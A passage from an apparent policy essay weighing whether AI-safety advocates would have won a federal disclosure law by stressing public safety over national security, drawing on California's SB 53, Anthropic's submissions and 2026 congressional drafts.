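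Federal inaction also helped the state bills. Newsom's announcement said SB 53 was important because the federal government had failed to pass a sensible AI policy. When Newsom signed a later California law on outside assessments of AI, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If a different argument had won a modest federal law in 2024, that law might have overridden some of these state laws or kept them from passing.

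The same advocates often worked in both Sacramento and Washington. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic endorsed American dominance in AI. Later that year it told California's legislators that, without SB 53, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The passage the committee quotes doesn't mention China. Anthropic chose its argument to suit its audience, so its success in Sacramento is weak evidence that the same argument would have worked in Congress.

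### Would other arguments have won more in Washington?

The best reason to think so is that people in Washington seem to find the content of the state laws acceptable. The draft House bill of June 2026 contained disclosure and incident rules similar to California's and New York's, along with independent audits, according to legal researchers at LawAI. That month OpenAI proposed writing all three state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, a method Khan describes as "reverse federalism". Both proposals borrowed from laws whose supporters had spoken mainly of public safety and transparency. By contrast, a bill on frontier models introduced in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress cited terrorists, hostile states and a hearing on threats to national security, and it never became law.

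On this view, advocates wasted their best opportunity. In 2023 and 2024 politicians had few fixed opinions about AI, and both parties could have appealed to parents' anger about social media. A campaign for openness and child safety could have built the public support that Leicht thinks advocates lacked, and it could have covered loss of control from the start. Even a law that only required disclosure would have been harder for Trump to remove than an executive order.

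The counterargument is that Washington had already heard and rejected these arguments. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had combined security with civil rights and consumer protection, and officials then dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness". House Republican leaders had ruled out meaningful AI regulation even before the 2024 election. Advocates who relied on public safety alone would have had no chip controls to defend and less to offer a Republican commerce secretary. Congress had three state laws to copy by July 2026 and sponsors from both parties, but it still hadn't passed its own law by December.

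Industry support is also less reassuring than it looks, because companies had reason to accept a federal disclosure law if it got rid of stricter state rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warned that under a summer 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act, a court could strike down the federal duties but leave the ban on state rules in place.

The first case is stronger for 2023 and 2024, and the second is stronger for the period after January 2025. As a rough guess, a federal disclosure law like SB 53 had a 10 percent chance of passing by the end of 2026 with the arguments advocates actually used, and would have had a 20 percent chance if they had put public safety first from 2023. Since no such law passed, these guesses imply a chance of between about 11 percent (0.10 ÷ 0.90) and 22 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.90) that putting public safety first would have produced one. Dropping the security argument altogether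 would, on the earlier guess, have cut the US testing centre's chance of surviving 2025 from 85 to 60 percent. But advocates could have put public safety first in Congress and still talked about weapons to the Commerce Department.
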